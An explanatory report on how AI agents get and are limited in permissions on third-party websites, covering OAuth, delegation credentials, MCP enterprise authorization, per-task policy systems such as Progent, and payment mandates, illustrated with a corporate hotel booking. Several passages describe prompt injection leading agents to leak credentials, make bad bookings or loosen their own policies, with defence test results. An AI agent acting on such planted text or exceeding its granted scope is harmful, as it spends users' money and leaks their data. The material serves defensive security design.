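# Permission Models for AI Agents on Third-Party Websites and Services

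## Who gives an agent permission, and when

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking, paying or calling an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Many of these actions happen on websites that neither the user nor the company that built the agent owns. A permission model is the arrangement that determines what the agent may do there.

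Several parties help decide what an agent may do. The user is the person the agent acts for. The deployer is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, for itself or for its customers. A separate company, the maker, often supplies the agent or the language model inside it. The service is the third-party website, API or business that the agent deals with. One party can hold two of these roles. For example, someone who runs an agent on a home laptop is both user and deployer.

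For example, a company might use an agent to book travel for its staff. An employee has a meeting in another city, and the agent must book a refundable two-night hotel stay for at most €400. The employee is the user, the company is the deployer, an AI developer is the maker, and a hotel booking site is the service.

Each of them controls something that the others do not. The employee can agree to the dates and to the use of a personal loyalty account. The company controls its money. The maker can train the agent to decline certain purchases, but it cannot admit the agent to the booking site. The site controls its own accounts and servers, and it may turn away automated customers however much the employee wants the room. (Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser, concerns this last conflict.)

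One party's consent does not count as another's. Agents often pause and ask the user to click "approve" in the agent's own window. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practice by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, holds that this click authorises nothing by itself, because the server that issues permissions for the service still has to issue one. A deployer can also block certain sites or actions on its own side, but *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) observes that this does not tell the service about the limit. A booking site that receives a €600 order from the company's agent cannot know that the agent's limit was €400.

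Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. A booking site may be certain that a request comes from a company's agent and still let the agent only look at prices. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, divides authentication for agents into two parts. The service has to recognise the agent software, and it has to recognise the user and capture what the user meant to delegate. A service that checks only the user can tell whose account is in use, but not whether a person or a program is using it.

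### Passwords and OAuth

The quickest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password, but the agent can then do everything the user can do. At the booking site, that might include cancelling other trips, viewing past stays, changing the account's e-mail address and paying with any stored card. A password cannot limit the agent to booking one refundable stay for at most €400.

The problems with sharing passwords with outside software predate AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several. The software has to store the password, typically in readable form, and the service has to keep accepting passwords despite their known weaknesses. The account's owner cannot limit how long the access lasts or what it covers. To revoke one program's access, the owner must change the password, which cuts off all the others as well. A breach of any one program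 exposes the password and all the data it protects.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at the US standards institute, describes sharing personal and workplace passwords with agents as a common pattern. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry and gives no count, so it is better evidence that the practice exists than of how widespread it is. The post's main concern is accountability. If an agent signs in as an employee, the site's records show only the employee, so nobody can tell from them which of the two took an action. API keys that stay valid for months carry a similar risk, since anyone who obtains a key can use it.

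OAuth is the standard that lets a user give software access to an account at a service without sharing the password. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a separate credential for that purpose.

The standard defines four roles, which map easily onto the hotel booking. The employee is the "resource owner" and the agent is the "client". The site's "authorization server" signs people in and issues credentials, while its "resource server" holds the bookings and answers requests about them. The last two may be the same machine. If the employee has an account at the site and the site supports OAuth, the ordinary grant runs like this:

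1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server's sign-in page. With the browser go the agent's identifier, the permissions it wants, the address to which the browser should return, and a value by which the agent can match the reply to its own request.
2. The employee signs in on that page, and the server establishes whether the employee grants or refuses what the agent is asking for. The agent never sees the password.
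3. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorization server and, in the same request, proves its own identity.
5. The server checks that the code is valid and that it belongs to this agent and this return address. It then issues an access token, which the agent shows to the resource server with each later request.

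Issuing a code first keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it, and makes the agent identify itself before it receives anything of lasting use.

An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that proves what the software may do. The token in Hardt's sample response lasts an hour. Each token has one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read" or "write". Each service chooses its own names. The booking site might offer one scope for viewing bookings and another for making them. If the agent requests both, the server may grant only the first, but it must then report which scope it granted. The server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without sending the employee back to the sign-in page.

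Scopes are coarse, so one for making bookings would not ordinarily distinguish a refundable room at €380 from a non-refundable one at €900. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software request more detailed permissions. If a service supports nothing like this, the price limit has to be enforced somewhere else.

Access granted through a token is far simpler to withdraw than access granted through a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a procedure in which the agent's software sends the token back to the authorization server, which cancels it and may cancel the whole grant. The employee can also revoke the grant, and the service can cancel tokens in response to a security threat. The password stays the same and other programs keep working. However, cancellation does not always take effect immediately.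 Some tokens contain everything the resource server needs to validate them, so it may keep accepting a cancelled token without checking with the authorization server. This is one reason to give access tokens short lifetimes. Once the refresh token is cancelled, the agent loses access when its current access token expires.

Kasselman and colleagues apply this grant to AI agents with few changes. Their tokens identify both the agent and the user, so the site can record that the agent made the booking and for whom. South calls this delegation, as opposed to the impersonation that a shared password allows. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the agent's language model never have access to the credentials, because text planted on a web page might otherwise cause the model to disclose them. If no individual's account is involved, the agent can obtain a token on its own behalf, without a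 user signing in. A corporate travel account could work that way.

The 2012 standard also let software collect the user's password once and exchange it for a token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) now forbids this, partly because it trains people to type their passwords in places other than the service's sign-in page.

All this protects the user only if the service supports OAuth and the agent uses it. Some agents instead operate a web browser, clicking the same buttons a person would. South warns that these agents bypass the controls built around APIs, and that a site can hardly tell their actions from the user's. If the employee has already signed in and the agent takes over the browser, there may be no scoped token, in which case the agent has all the access the password would have given it.

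### Two questions and four cases

In an OAuth grant, the user and the service decide together at the moment the agent asks for access. Other arrangements differ in who decides or when. With advance permission, somebody decides before the agent makes its request. With request-time permission, somebody grants access, refuses it or sets a price when the agent asks for a particular thing. Four cases cover most arrangements in use or under development.

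| Who decides, and when | The decision in the hotel example |
|---|---|
| The deployer, in advance | The company restricts the agent to approved booking sites and to refundable two-night stays of at most €400. |
| The service, in advance | The booking site publishes a rule that agents may search freely but may book only through a signed-in account. |
| The service, at request time | When the agent asks for a particular room, the site checks its token and accepts the booking, refuses it or demands something more. |
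| The user, at request time | Before the agent pays, the employee looks at the hotel, the price and the cancellation terms and says yes or no. |

A user who sets a limit before the task begins is also giving permission in advance. The deployer's software usually has to enforce that limit, though a digitally signed mandate can record it for others to check. OAuth combines permission on request with permission in advance. When the agent asks for access, the employee and the site decide whether to grant it. The token then works as advance permission for every request within its scope, until it expires or someone revokes it. If the agent later needs more access, it can ask for wider permission, which is known as step-up.

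The timing of a permission determines what the person or organisation granting it can know. When a company writes its travel rules, it knows its budget but not which hotels will have rooms in March. The employee who approves the booking sees the actual hotel and terms. But South expects a single user's agents to make thousands of decisions a day, and people who face that many prompts start approving them without thinking. The site's operator knows which rooms are available and its own risk of fraud, but not the company's budget unless somebody passes it on.

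Real systems therefore combine the cases. Suppose the agent finds a refundable room for two nights at €385 on an approved site. The company's software lets the agent proceed because the site and the price are within its rules. The site's published rules allow a signed-in agent to book, its server accepts the token, and the employee approves the purchase on a phone. The agent has to pass all four checks to make the booking. South proposes a combination in which an administrator sets budgets and limits on data in advance, software lets routine requests through, and only unusual ones reach a person.

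A rule in such a chain is only as reliable as its enforcement. South and colleagues consider a user who pastes credit card details into the text an agent works from and tells it to keep to a budget. The user is then relying on the model to follow the instruction and on nobody tricking it into doing otherwise. They would rather have the booking service store the card securely and have software enforce an explicit spending limit. The company in the example could likewise write "at most €400" in the agent's instructions, which a capable model will usually obey, or put the limit in payment software that declines anything higher whatever the model does.

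### Services and needs that nobody listed

Permission is easiest to arrange when everyone knows beforehand which services a program will use. OAuth began from that assumption. Lodderstedt and colleagues recall that operators deployed the software with the servers' addresses already set, and that trust between the parties rested on this. The assumption had already weakened before AI agents arrived, as a single e-mail program, for example, came to serve customers of many providers. Agents weaken it much further because they find services while running, and new needs arise mid-task. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft of a new protocol for agents, takes this as its starting point.

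If none of the approved sites has a refundable room under €400, the agent might search more widely and find a small hotel that sells its own rooms, at €370 for two nights. The hotel requires a new account, the employee's date of birth and a deposit. Nobody at the company approved this hotel in advance or thought about deposits. The hotel has never dealt with the agent and has no particular reason to trust it. South notes that the agent in such cases needs consent to deal with a service the user may not have known existed a moment earlier. South proposes that the agent pause and send an approval request to a device the user trusts. That is sensible, but it works only if somebody answers before the room is taken.

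Some of the technical means for an agent to connect to an unfamiliar service already exist. Kasselman and colleagues explain how a service can publish the address of its authorization server, so that an agent can find where to request access without help, and how a program can register itself with a server that has no record of it. South points out that if anyone can register this way, the service accumulates anonymous clients with no accountable party behind them. Neither mechanism determines what access the agent should request. Kasselman and colleagues assume that a planning step will turn a task stated in ordinary language into a list of the access it requires, but they treat the method as outside the scope of their draft.

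The omitted step, listing the permissions a task needs, is the hard part of least privilege, the rule that software should hold only those permissions. An engineer can write the list for a payroll program in an afternoon, but how to do it for an agent is an open question. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is for Super Intelligence, NCCoE's term for AI), offers a summary of the replies and invites further comments. The project's first phase covers agents inside enterprises and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources,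 which is what the company's agent is to the small hotel.

South also locates the difficulty at the boundary between organisations. In South's account, existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation oversees both the agent and the tools it uses. They begin to fail when the agent crosses into another organisation's domain, as it does whenever it books a hotel, or when it keeps working for hours after the user has left.

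The company can grant broad permission, which lets the agent open accounts and pay deposits wherever it finds a suitable room, but gives it powers it won't need on most days. NIST warns that agents with a broad goal try several routes to it and, if their access is also broad, may use tools or data that nobody expected. If the company grants narrow permission instead, the agent has to stop at the small hotel's registration page and ask for permission to continue.

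## Access rules a deployer sets before the agent runs

Before the agent runs, the deployer can decide which sites it may reach, what it may do there and how long its access lasts. Software outside the language model has to enforce those decisions, because text planted on a web page (prompt injection) can lead a model to ignore its instructions. South describes the usual arrangement, in which a gateway intercepts each request the agent makes and passes the details to a separate policy service. That service holds the deployer's rules and returns "permit" or "deny". Security staff can then change a rule in one place without altering the agent.

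### Allowlists, vaults and accounts

An allowlist is a list of the sites or tools the agent may use, and the gateway blocks everything else. (A tool is a function that the agent's software makes available to the model, such as "search hotels" or "send e-mail".) South and colleagues favour such rules for resources, such as websites, files and tools, because ordinary software can compare a request with a list without interpreting anything. Tasks are harder to restrict this way. An agent limited to three booking sites can still use them to book a non-refundable suite or cancel a colleague's trip. The company can add conditions, for instance that the agent may use the booking tool only for two nights at a refundable rate, but rules this detailed soon get long and often need rewriting for each new service.

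A company can keep passwords and API keys in a credential vault, a separate store that the model cannot open, because an allowlist does not protect credentials the model can read. When the model requests a booking, software between the model and the site adds the credential to the request. South describes a similar gateway for services that were not designed for agents. It checks the agent's own token and exchanges it for the plain API key that the service expects. A planted instruction cannot make the model reveal a key it has never seen, but it can still cause the model to request a bad booking, and the software will add the correct key to that request.

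The company can also give the agent its own identity. South expects most companies to begin by registering an agent with its model, maker and version, much as they register any background program. The company could instead derive the agent's identity from the employee's session. This identity is distinct from the employee's but has no authority apart from it. A registered identity would suit a corporate travel account, and a session-derived one would suit a booking that uses the employee's loyalty account.

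A separate identity also makes the agent easier to remove. South warns that cancelling an agent's credentials may leave its registration and trusted connections in place, and an attacker who has taken over the agent could exploit them later. The company should therefore also delete the agent's identity and notify every connected service. A draft extension to SCIM, the protocol many companies use to add and remove staff accounts, would let companies remove agents the same way they remove employees who leave.

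Access should also expire automatically, in case nobody remembers to remove it. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a prototype that sorts agents into three levels of trust and gives the less trusted ones shorter-lived keys. Each key has two time limits. The longer limit is one day for the most trusted agents and six hours for the least trusted, and the shorter limit is two hours for the most trusted and five minutes for the least trusted. But an agent can do a lot in five minutes. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead. This suits the hotel example because the company wants only one booking, so the credential could stop working after one.

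Whichever of these controls a deployer uses, it must decide what to allow, and the usual starting point is the overlap between what the user may do and what the task requires. Suppose the employee may view the whole team's trips and book rooms for up to €900. The task requires neither the team's trips nor the other €500, so the agent should get neither. If the agent could do more than its user, a junior employee could read the directors' travel plans by asking the agent for them. An agent that isn't limited to the task can do everything the employee can, as with a shared password. South adds that when several people see an agent's output, its permissions should be consistent with theirs, so an agent that posts in a team chat should not draw on files that only one member may open.

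Companies already keep records of *U*, in the form of roles and groups. Nobody keeps a record of *T*.

### A credential that the service can check

A limit on the company's side is invisible to the booking site. South and colleagues propose a delegation credential that would make it visible. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for signing people in, in which an "OpenID provider" (Google, say, or a company's own sign-on system) vouches for a user's identity. The employee signs in to the provider, registers the agent there and then authorises it. The credential brings together three tokens:

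- The **user's ID token** identifies the employee. The provider signs it, and it is the same kind of token that people use for everyday logins.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It may hold only a unique identifier, or it may also describe the agent's capabilities and known limitations.
- The **delegation token** authorises this agent to act for this employee. The employee signs it. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as a hash (a digital fingerprint), along with the scope of the permission and an expiry time or an address for checking whether the employee has revoked it.

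The booking site verifies the delegation token's signature, confirms that the two references lead to valid ID tokens from a provider it trusts, and checks that the permission is still in force. It then compares the agent's request with the scope. In South and colleagues' example of a web-browsing agent, the scope lists approved sites, permitted actions and a spending limit, and websites automatically block anything outside it. A site that received a €600 order from the company's agent could now check it against the €400 limit.

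Few employees can write an agent's scope as formal access rules. South and colleagues argue that ordinary language is not enough on its own, because a phrase like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning and a model can be tricked into misreading it. They propose that the user describe the limits in plain words, a language model translate them into formal rules, and the user correct and approve the result. A limit such as "refundable, two nights, at most €400" is easy to translate, but "somewhere near the office" is vague, and the employee might approve a five-kilometre radius without noticing it. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss such errors, especially in long policies, and they leave testing these translations to later work.

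South and colleagues' paper proposes a design but reports no experiment, and the design relies heavily on the service to apply the limits. They concede that when another party has to do this, its reliability becomes a critical point of failure. A site that earns commission on a €600 room also has little reason to refuse the booking. The design also reduces privacy, because the OpenID provider can see which services the agent signs in to. W3C Verifiable Credentials, signed statements that a user can present without going through one central provider, would reveal less, but services have much less ready-made software for renewing and revoking these credentials.

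### Central approval in the Model Context Protocol

Companies have been quicker to adopt a scheme that requires less of employees. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. A service offers its tools through an MCP server, and the agent's application connects to that server as a client. Normally each employee has to authorise each connection through OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system staff use to sign in to their work software.

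Suppose the booking site runs an MCP server and already accepts logins from the company's identity provider. The connection then works as follows:

1. An administrator adds the site to the company's register of approved servers and specifies which groups of staff may use it.
2. The employee signs in to the agent's application with the company login, and the identity provider issues an ID token.
3. The application returns the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the booking site. The provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues an ID-JAG (short for Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), a signed statement addressed to the site's authorization server.
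4. The application sends the ID-JAG to that server, which validates it and issues an access token.
5. The application shows the access token to the site's MCP server with each request, as in ordinary OAuth.

The company decides whether its staff may request access, but its system never issues the access token. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind the extension, allows the site's authorization server to reject the ID-JAG or grant narrower scopes under its own policy.

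Employees no longer see the redirect to the site, the choice of account or the consent page. Supabase (2026), a database company, reports that each person who connected Anthropic's Claude to Supabase previously had to approve a separate consent request, and only an organisation's owners could authorise the connection. Now an administrator authorises it once, and employees find it ready when they sign in, limited to the projects and permissions they already have. Removing the choice of account also makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, as the Model Context Protocol project noted when it declared the extension stable in June 2026. But the consent page also showed employees what access the agent was getting, and without it they may not know unless the company tells them another way.

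The scheme handles *U* well but hardly handles *T*, because an employee's groups and roles determine the agent's access whether it is booking one room or reorganising a year of travel. InfoQ (2026) points out that the architecture separates identity policy from the tool call. The identity provider decides whether to allow the connection, but the agent's later requests go straight to the service, so the company's system won't block a non-refundable €900 room if the token covers bookings. Parecki and colleagues do allow an ID-JAG to carry more detailed permissions than scopes, which could include a price limit if both the company and the site supported it.

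Revocation also may not take full effect immediately. The project's documentation says that removing an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect at once across all MCP clients, but the site sets the lifetime of its own access tokens. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* explains that Claude uses a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider to get new ID-JAGs without involving the employee, so services can keep their access tokens short-lived, for example at one hour. Revocation stops that renewal, but a token issued just beforehand may still work for most of the hour.

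The extension also requires the site to already trust the company's identity provider. Anthropic further requires the site to recognise Claude as a client before the first ID-JAG arrives, which excludes software that registers itself on the spot. The first services to support the extension were Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, all suppliers of workplace software, and a small hotel is unlikely to support it soon.

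### Passing permission from one agent to another

The company's travel agent might delegate the room search to a second agent that specialises in hotels. If it hands over its own token, the search agent can also make and cancel bookings. South argues that permissions should narrow at each step of delegation, which the identity field calls scope attenuation. The travel agent may search, book and use the loyalty account, but it would pass on only the right to search. An attacker who takes over the search agent could then search for hotels and do little else.

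South describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. In OAuth Token Exchange, the travel agent requests a token with fewer permissions from an authorization server and gives it to the search agent. The server can revoke the token later, but every handover requires another request to it. The Macaroons and Biscuits token formats avoid that request by letting the holder add restrictions directly, such as "search only" or "today only". This is faster and works between agents that share no server, but it makes revocation much harder because there is no central record of who holds which copy. South calls revocation along such chains a critical and largely unsolved problem.

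If two employees share a search agent and one withdraws permission, the other should not lose access. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a graph. If someone cuts one link, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path of authorization leads to it.

The booking site's operator may also want to know who is behind a request. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) presents a token with one field for the user and another, called "act", for the agent. Each additional agent adds another "act" entry inside the last, so a booking that passed through three agents would carry the identities of the employee and all three agents. This works inside a company whose sign-on system issues the tokens. An outside hotel would have to trust that system and be able to interpret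 its tokens, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds no widely deployed token format that carries a delegation chain the recipient can verify cryptographically.

Agents also pass instructions to each other in ordinary language, so the receiving agent can misread a limit. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with a structured version of the permission as it understood it, for the user or the first agent to approve. If the search agent had read "€400" as a price per night, the mistake would show up in that reply, before anyone booked an €800 stay.

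### Policies written for each task

None of this produces *T*, the list of what a particular task requires. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes that list and ordinary software enforces it. A Progent policy is a set of rules about tools and the inputs, or arguments, the agent gives them. For the hotel booking, it might allow the search tool without conditions, and the booking tool only when the stay is two nights, the rate is refundable and the total is at most €400. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an explanation and can try something else.

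The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy, such as restricting the booking tool to one hotel once the agent has chosen it.

Such proposals may be based on untrusted text, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, to compare each new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows any tool call that the old one blocked, it needs approval, either from a person or under a rule written in advance. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. A planted message might persuade the model to propose a policy that allows e-mailing the employee's inbox to a stranger, but that policy cannot take effect without approval.

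Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The first, AgentDojo, covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. The second, ASB, has ten other scenarios. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Test | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, every expansion approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
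| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, first policy only, no updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B as the agent | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o, every expansion approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

With GPT-4o, agents completed about as many of their users' tasks with Progent as without it. With other models and no attack, completion stayed level or fell slightly. Shi and colleagues also tested a cruder defence, in which a model chooses the necessary tools beforehand and removes the others, without regard to their arguments. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent, and agents completed fewer tasks, because each tool was either fully available or missing. That is a good reason for the company to do more than list the allowed tools.

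The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and two of them already resisted most attacks unaided, so the drop from 39.9% probably overstates what a company would gain with a current model. The tests also leave a gap for hotel bookings, because Shi and colleagues excluded two of AgentDojo's travel attacks that try to steer the agent from the right hotel to another legitimate one. They reason that an attacker who controls the listing could falsify it, which would fool a person too. That is a fair point, but a planted recommendation for a worse room at €395 could plausibly lose the company money while satisfying every rule in the policy. Progent also cannot govern an agent that clicks through web pages on a screen, since its rules apply to tool calls with text inputs.

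*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and poisoned tool results might loosen a policy during an update. Comparing the old and new policies largely answers the second objection, provided that whoever approves expansions reviews them carefully. Even when Shi and colleagues approved everything automatically and aimed attacks at the update process, attack success rose only marginally. The first objection stands because the solver can show that a new policy is no wider than the last one, but not that the first policy was right.

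*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which also has a model write a policy for each request. The model sees the request, the tools' documentation and other context the developer trusts. Ordinary software then checks each action the agent proposes against the policy. If it refuses an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can propose something different or ask the user to confirm. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca relies on a model to generate policies without any deterministic verification. The same is true of Progent's first policy, unless a person reviews it.

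### Tasks whose needs emerge along the way

The main objection to granting any permission in advance is that nobody can list everything an open-ended task will require. The small hotel required a new account, a date of birth and a deposit. To cover these in advance, the company's policy would have had to let the agent create accounts, give dates of birth and pay deposits at any hotel.

Software can instead generate a policy for each task. In one version, which South calls intent-based authorization, the user approves a goal, such as booking travel for a conference, and software turns it into a set of narrow permissions. Progent provides some evidence that this can work. Its first policy alone cut attack success to 2.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed, and only 6% of later updates were expansions that needed approval. So for most of these tasks, the request was enough to predict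 what access the agent would need.

But Shi and colleagues attribute the strength of the first policy partly to many of the requests having clearly defined goals. "Book a refundable two-night stay for at most €400" has such a goal, unlike "sort out my trip". The model also writes the policy from a list of existing tools, whereas the small hotel was not on any list. A low rate of expansions on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that expansions would be rare for an agent that finds new services as it goes.

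Progent would treat creating an account on the small hotel's registration page as an expansion of the agent's permissions. If the company denies all expansions, the agent cannot book the room. If it approves them all, it also approves those an attacker requests. If it sends them to the employee, the agent must wait for an answer. Generated policies make these requests less frequent, but each one still requires a decision.

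The company can make some of those decisions beforehand, because it is easier to list what an agent must never do than everything it might need. Progent lets the company automatically approve harmless expansions of an agent's permissions, such as reading another hotel's cancellation terms, and send the rest to a person. Progent also supports fixed rules that apply before any policy written for a task. The company could not have foreseen the small hotel's deposit, but it can forbid every agent to send a passport scan or pay by bank transfer. Employees cannot override these rules by approving an expansion later.

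## Spending authority given in advance

A spending rule in the company's own software gives little protection if the agent also holds the company's credit card number. Anyone who obtains that number, from the agent or from a shop it used, can spend up to the card's credit limit. Payment companies therefore offer ways to set a spending limit on the payment method itself, so that a charge over the limit fails even if someone has tricked the agent.

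### Prepaid balances and payment tokens

The simplest method is a prepaid balance. The company loads €400 onto a virtual card, which is a card number without a plastic card, and gives the agent the number. The agent cannot spend more than the balance. Sellers can process the payment like any other card payment, so the method works even at a small hotel that has made no arrangements for agents. But the balance limits only the total, so the agent, or a thief who copied the number, could spend it on a non-refundable room or on gift cards. The limit can also block a good booking. If a hotel charges €372 for the room and holds another €100 against damage, the card needs €472.

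A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only under certain conditions, for example at one shop or from one phone. The card network or a payment company keeps the real number and matches the token to it when a charge arrives. A thief who steals a token for one shop cannot use it at another. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agentic Tokens and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which extend this technique to AI agents. In both designs the agent gets its own token for the user's card, and the user can limit what the agent spends. Cancelling the agent's token leaves the card itself working. (Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has a different purpose, which is to help shops recognise agents.)

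OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT and similar applications. Its token covers a single purchase. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how the token reaches the seller:

1. The buyer chooses a payment method and saves it in ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI sends the payment details, with a set of limits, directly to the seller's payment provider.
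3. The provider returns a token that carries those limits.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the seller when the purchase goes through.
5. The seller charges the token through its own payment provider, as it would for any other online sale.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol calls the limits an "allowance". The sample request in its *Delegate payment* allows one payment and specifies a maximum amount, a currency, a seller, a checkout session and an expiry time. For the hotel, the allowance could be a single payment of at most €372 to the booking site, for this checkout only, within the next hour. The site could not use the token to charge €600 or to charge again next month. Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token, which its *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account.

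None of these limits specifies what the buyer is getting, so the token could pay for either a refundable or a non-refundable room. The request also has no field for the buyer's signature, so the seller and the bank have to trust that the application asked the buyer first.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds the missing evidence in the form of mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. When Google announced AP2 in September 2025, more than 60 companies supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. That version had an Intent Mandate for the user's request, a Cart Mandate for the final basket and a Payment Mandate. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026 and which was still the documented version in August, has only two types:

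- The **Checkout Mandate** covers the goods. The agent shows it to the seller.
- The **Payment Mandate** covers the money. The agent shows it to the companies that handle the payment.

Each type of mandate has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. The open form serves roughly the same purpose as the old Intent Mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate.

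AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* starts from the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the model inside the user's own agent. Ordinary software has to carry out all the checks. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

| Role | In the hotel example | Main responsibility |
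|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | The company's travel agent | Finds the room, prepares the mandates and presents them |
| Trusted Surface | An approval screen on the employee's phone | Shows the employee the mandates and obtains consent before signing |
| Credential Provider | The digital wallet that holds the company's card | Checks the Payment Mandate before releasing a payment token |
| Merchant | The booking site | Signs the offer and checks the Checkout Mandate |
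| Merchant Payment Processor | The site's payment company | Checks that the token is meant for this purchase |

The Trusted Surface must not use a language model, because a manipulated model could show the employee one price and have another signed. The card network may also check the Payment Mandate. A single company can hold several roles, so the agent's supplier might also provide the wallet and the approval screen. This is convenient, but a fault or break-in at that company could defeat several checks at once.

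Who signs the closed mandates depends on whether the employee is present to approve the purchase. If so, the booking site first signs a checkout, which is a record of the room, the price and the terms. The approval screen displays the checkout, the employee confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the screen's software signs both closed mandates with the employee's key. This is close to an ordinary online purchase, except that it leaves a signed record of what the employee approved.

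If the employee will be away, they sign two open mandates beforehand, both containing the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable room, it signs the closed mandates with the matching private key and presents them with the open ones. The open mandates prove what the employee allowed, and the agent's signature proves that it is the agent the employee chose, so someone who stole only the open mandates could not use them.

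A booking site that has never dealt with the employee also needs a reason to trust the employee's signature. AP2 offers two ways to establish that trust. An organisation that the site already trusts, such as a bank, can issue the employee a digital credential to sign with. Alternatively, the agent's supplier can obtain the employee's consent and sign with its own key. The employee then needs no credential, but the signature is only the supplier's assurance that the employee agreed, so every site has to decide which suppliers to trust.

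### The hotel booking as a mandate

Suppose the agent finds two rooms on the booking site that each cost slightly more than €400 for the two nights. The employee, who is about to board a flight, tells the agent to make a refundable booking for either one if its price falls to €400 or less. The site has a code for each room on those dates. The agent turns the request into two open mandates, and the employee approves them on the phone.

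The open Checkout Mandate has two constraints:

- **Allowed merchants:** the booking site.
- **Line items:** one item, either DOUBLE-2N or TWIN-2N.

The open Payment Mandate has four:

- **Amount range:** at most 40,000 euro cents.
- **Allowed payees:** the booking site.
- **Allowed payment instruments:** the company's travel card.
- **Reference:** the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so that the money can pay only for a purchase under that mandate.

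Both mandates also have an expiry time, which AP2 recommends making as early as the task permits. The amount is in cents because AP2 counts money in the currency's smallest unit, so entering 400 for €400 would limit the agent to €4. One sample in the documentation contains a similar error, with a maximum of 100.50 in a field that should hold a whole number of cents.

During the flight, the price of the double room drops to €186 a night, or €372 for the stay. The agent goes to the checkout, and the site returns a signed record of the offer. The agent then signs the two closed mandates. The closed Checkout Mandate contains the signed record and its hash. The closed Payment Mandate contains the same hash, the booking site as payee, the travel card and an amount of 37,200 euro cents.

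Each party that receives a mandate first checks the signatures and confirms that the agent's key is the one in the open mandate. The remaining checks are these:

| Who checks | What the check requires | What the agent presented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking site | A seller on the allowed list | The booking site | Pass |
| Booking site | One item, DOUBLE-2N or TWIN-2N | One DOUBLE-2N | Pass |
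| Booking site | The hash of the latest checkout that the site signed | The same hash | Pass |
| Wallet | At most 40,000 euro cents | 37,200 euro cents | Pass, with €28 to spare |
| Wallet | A payee on the allowed list | The booking site | Pass |
| Wallet | The company's travel card | The company's travel card | Pass |
| Payment processor | A payment tied to this checkout and to the open Checkout Mandate | Matching hashes | Pass |

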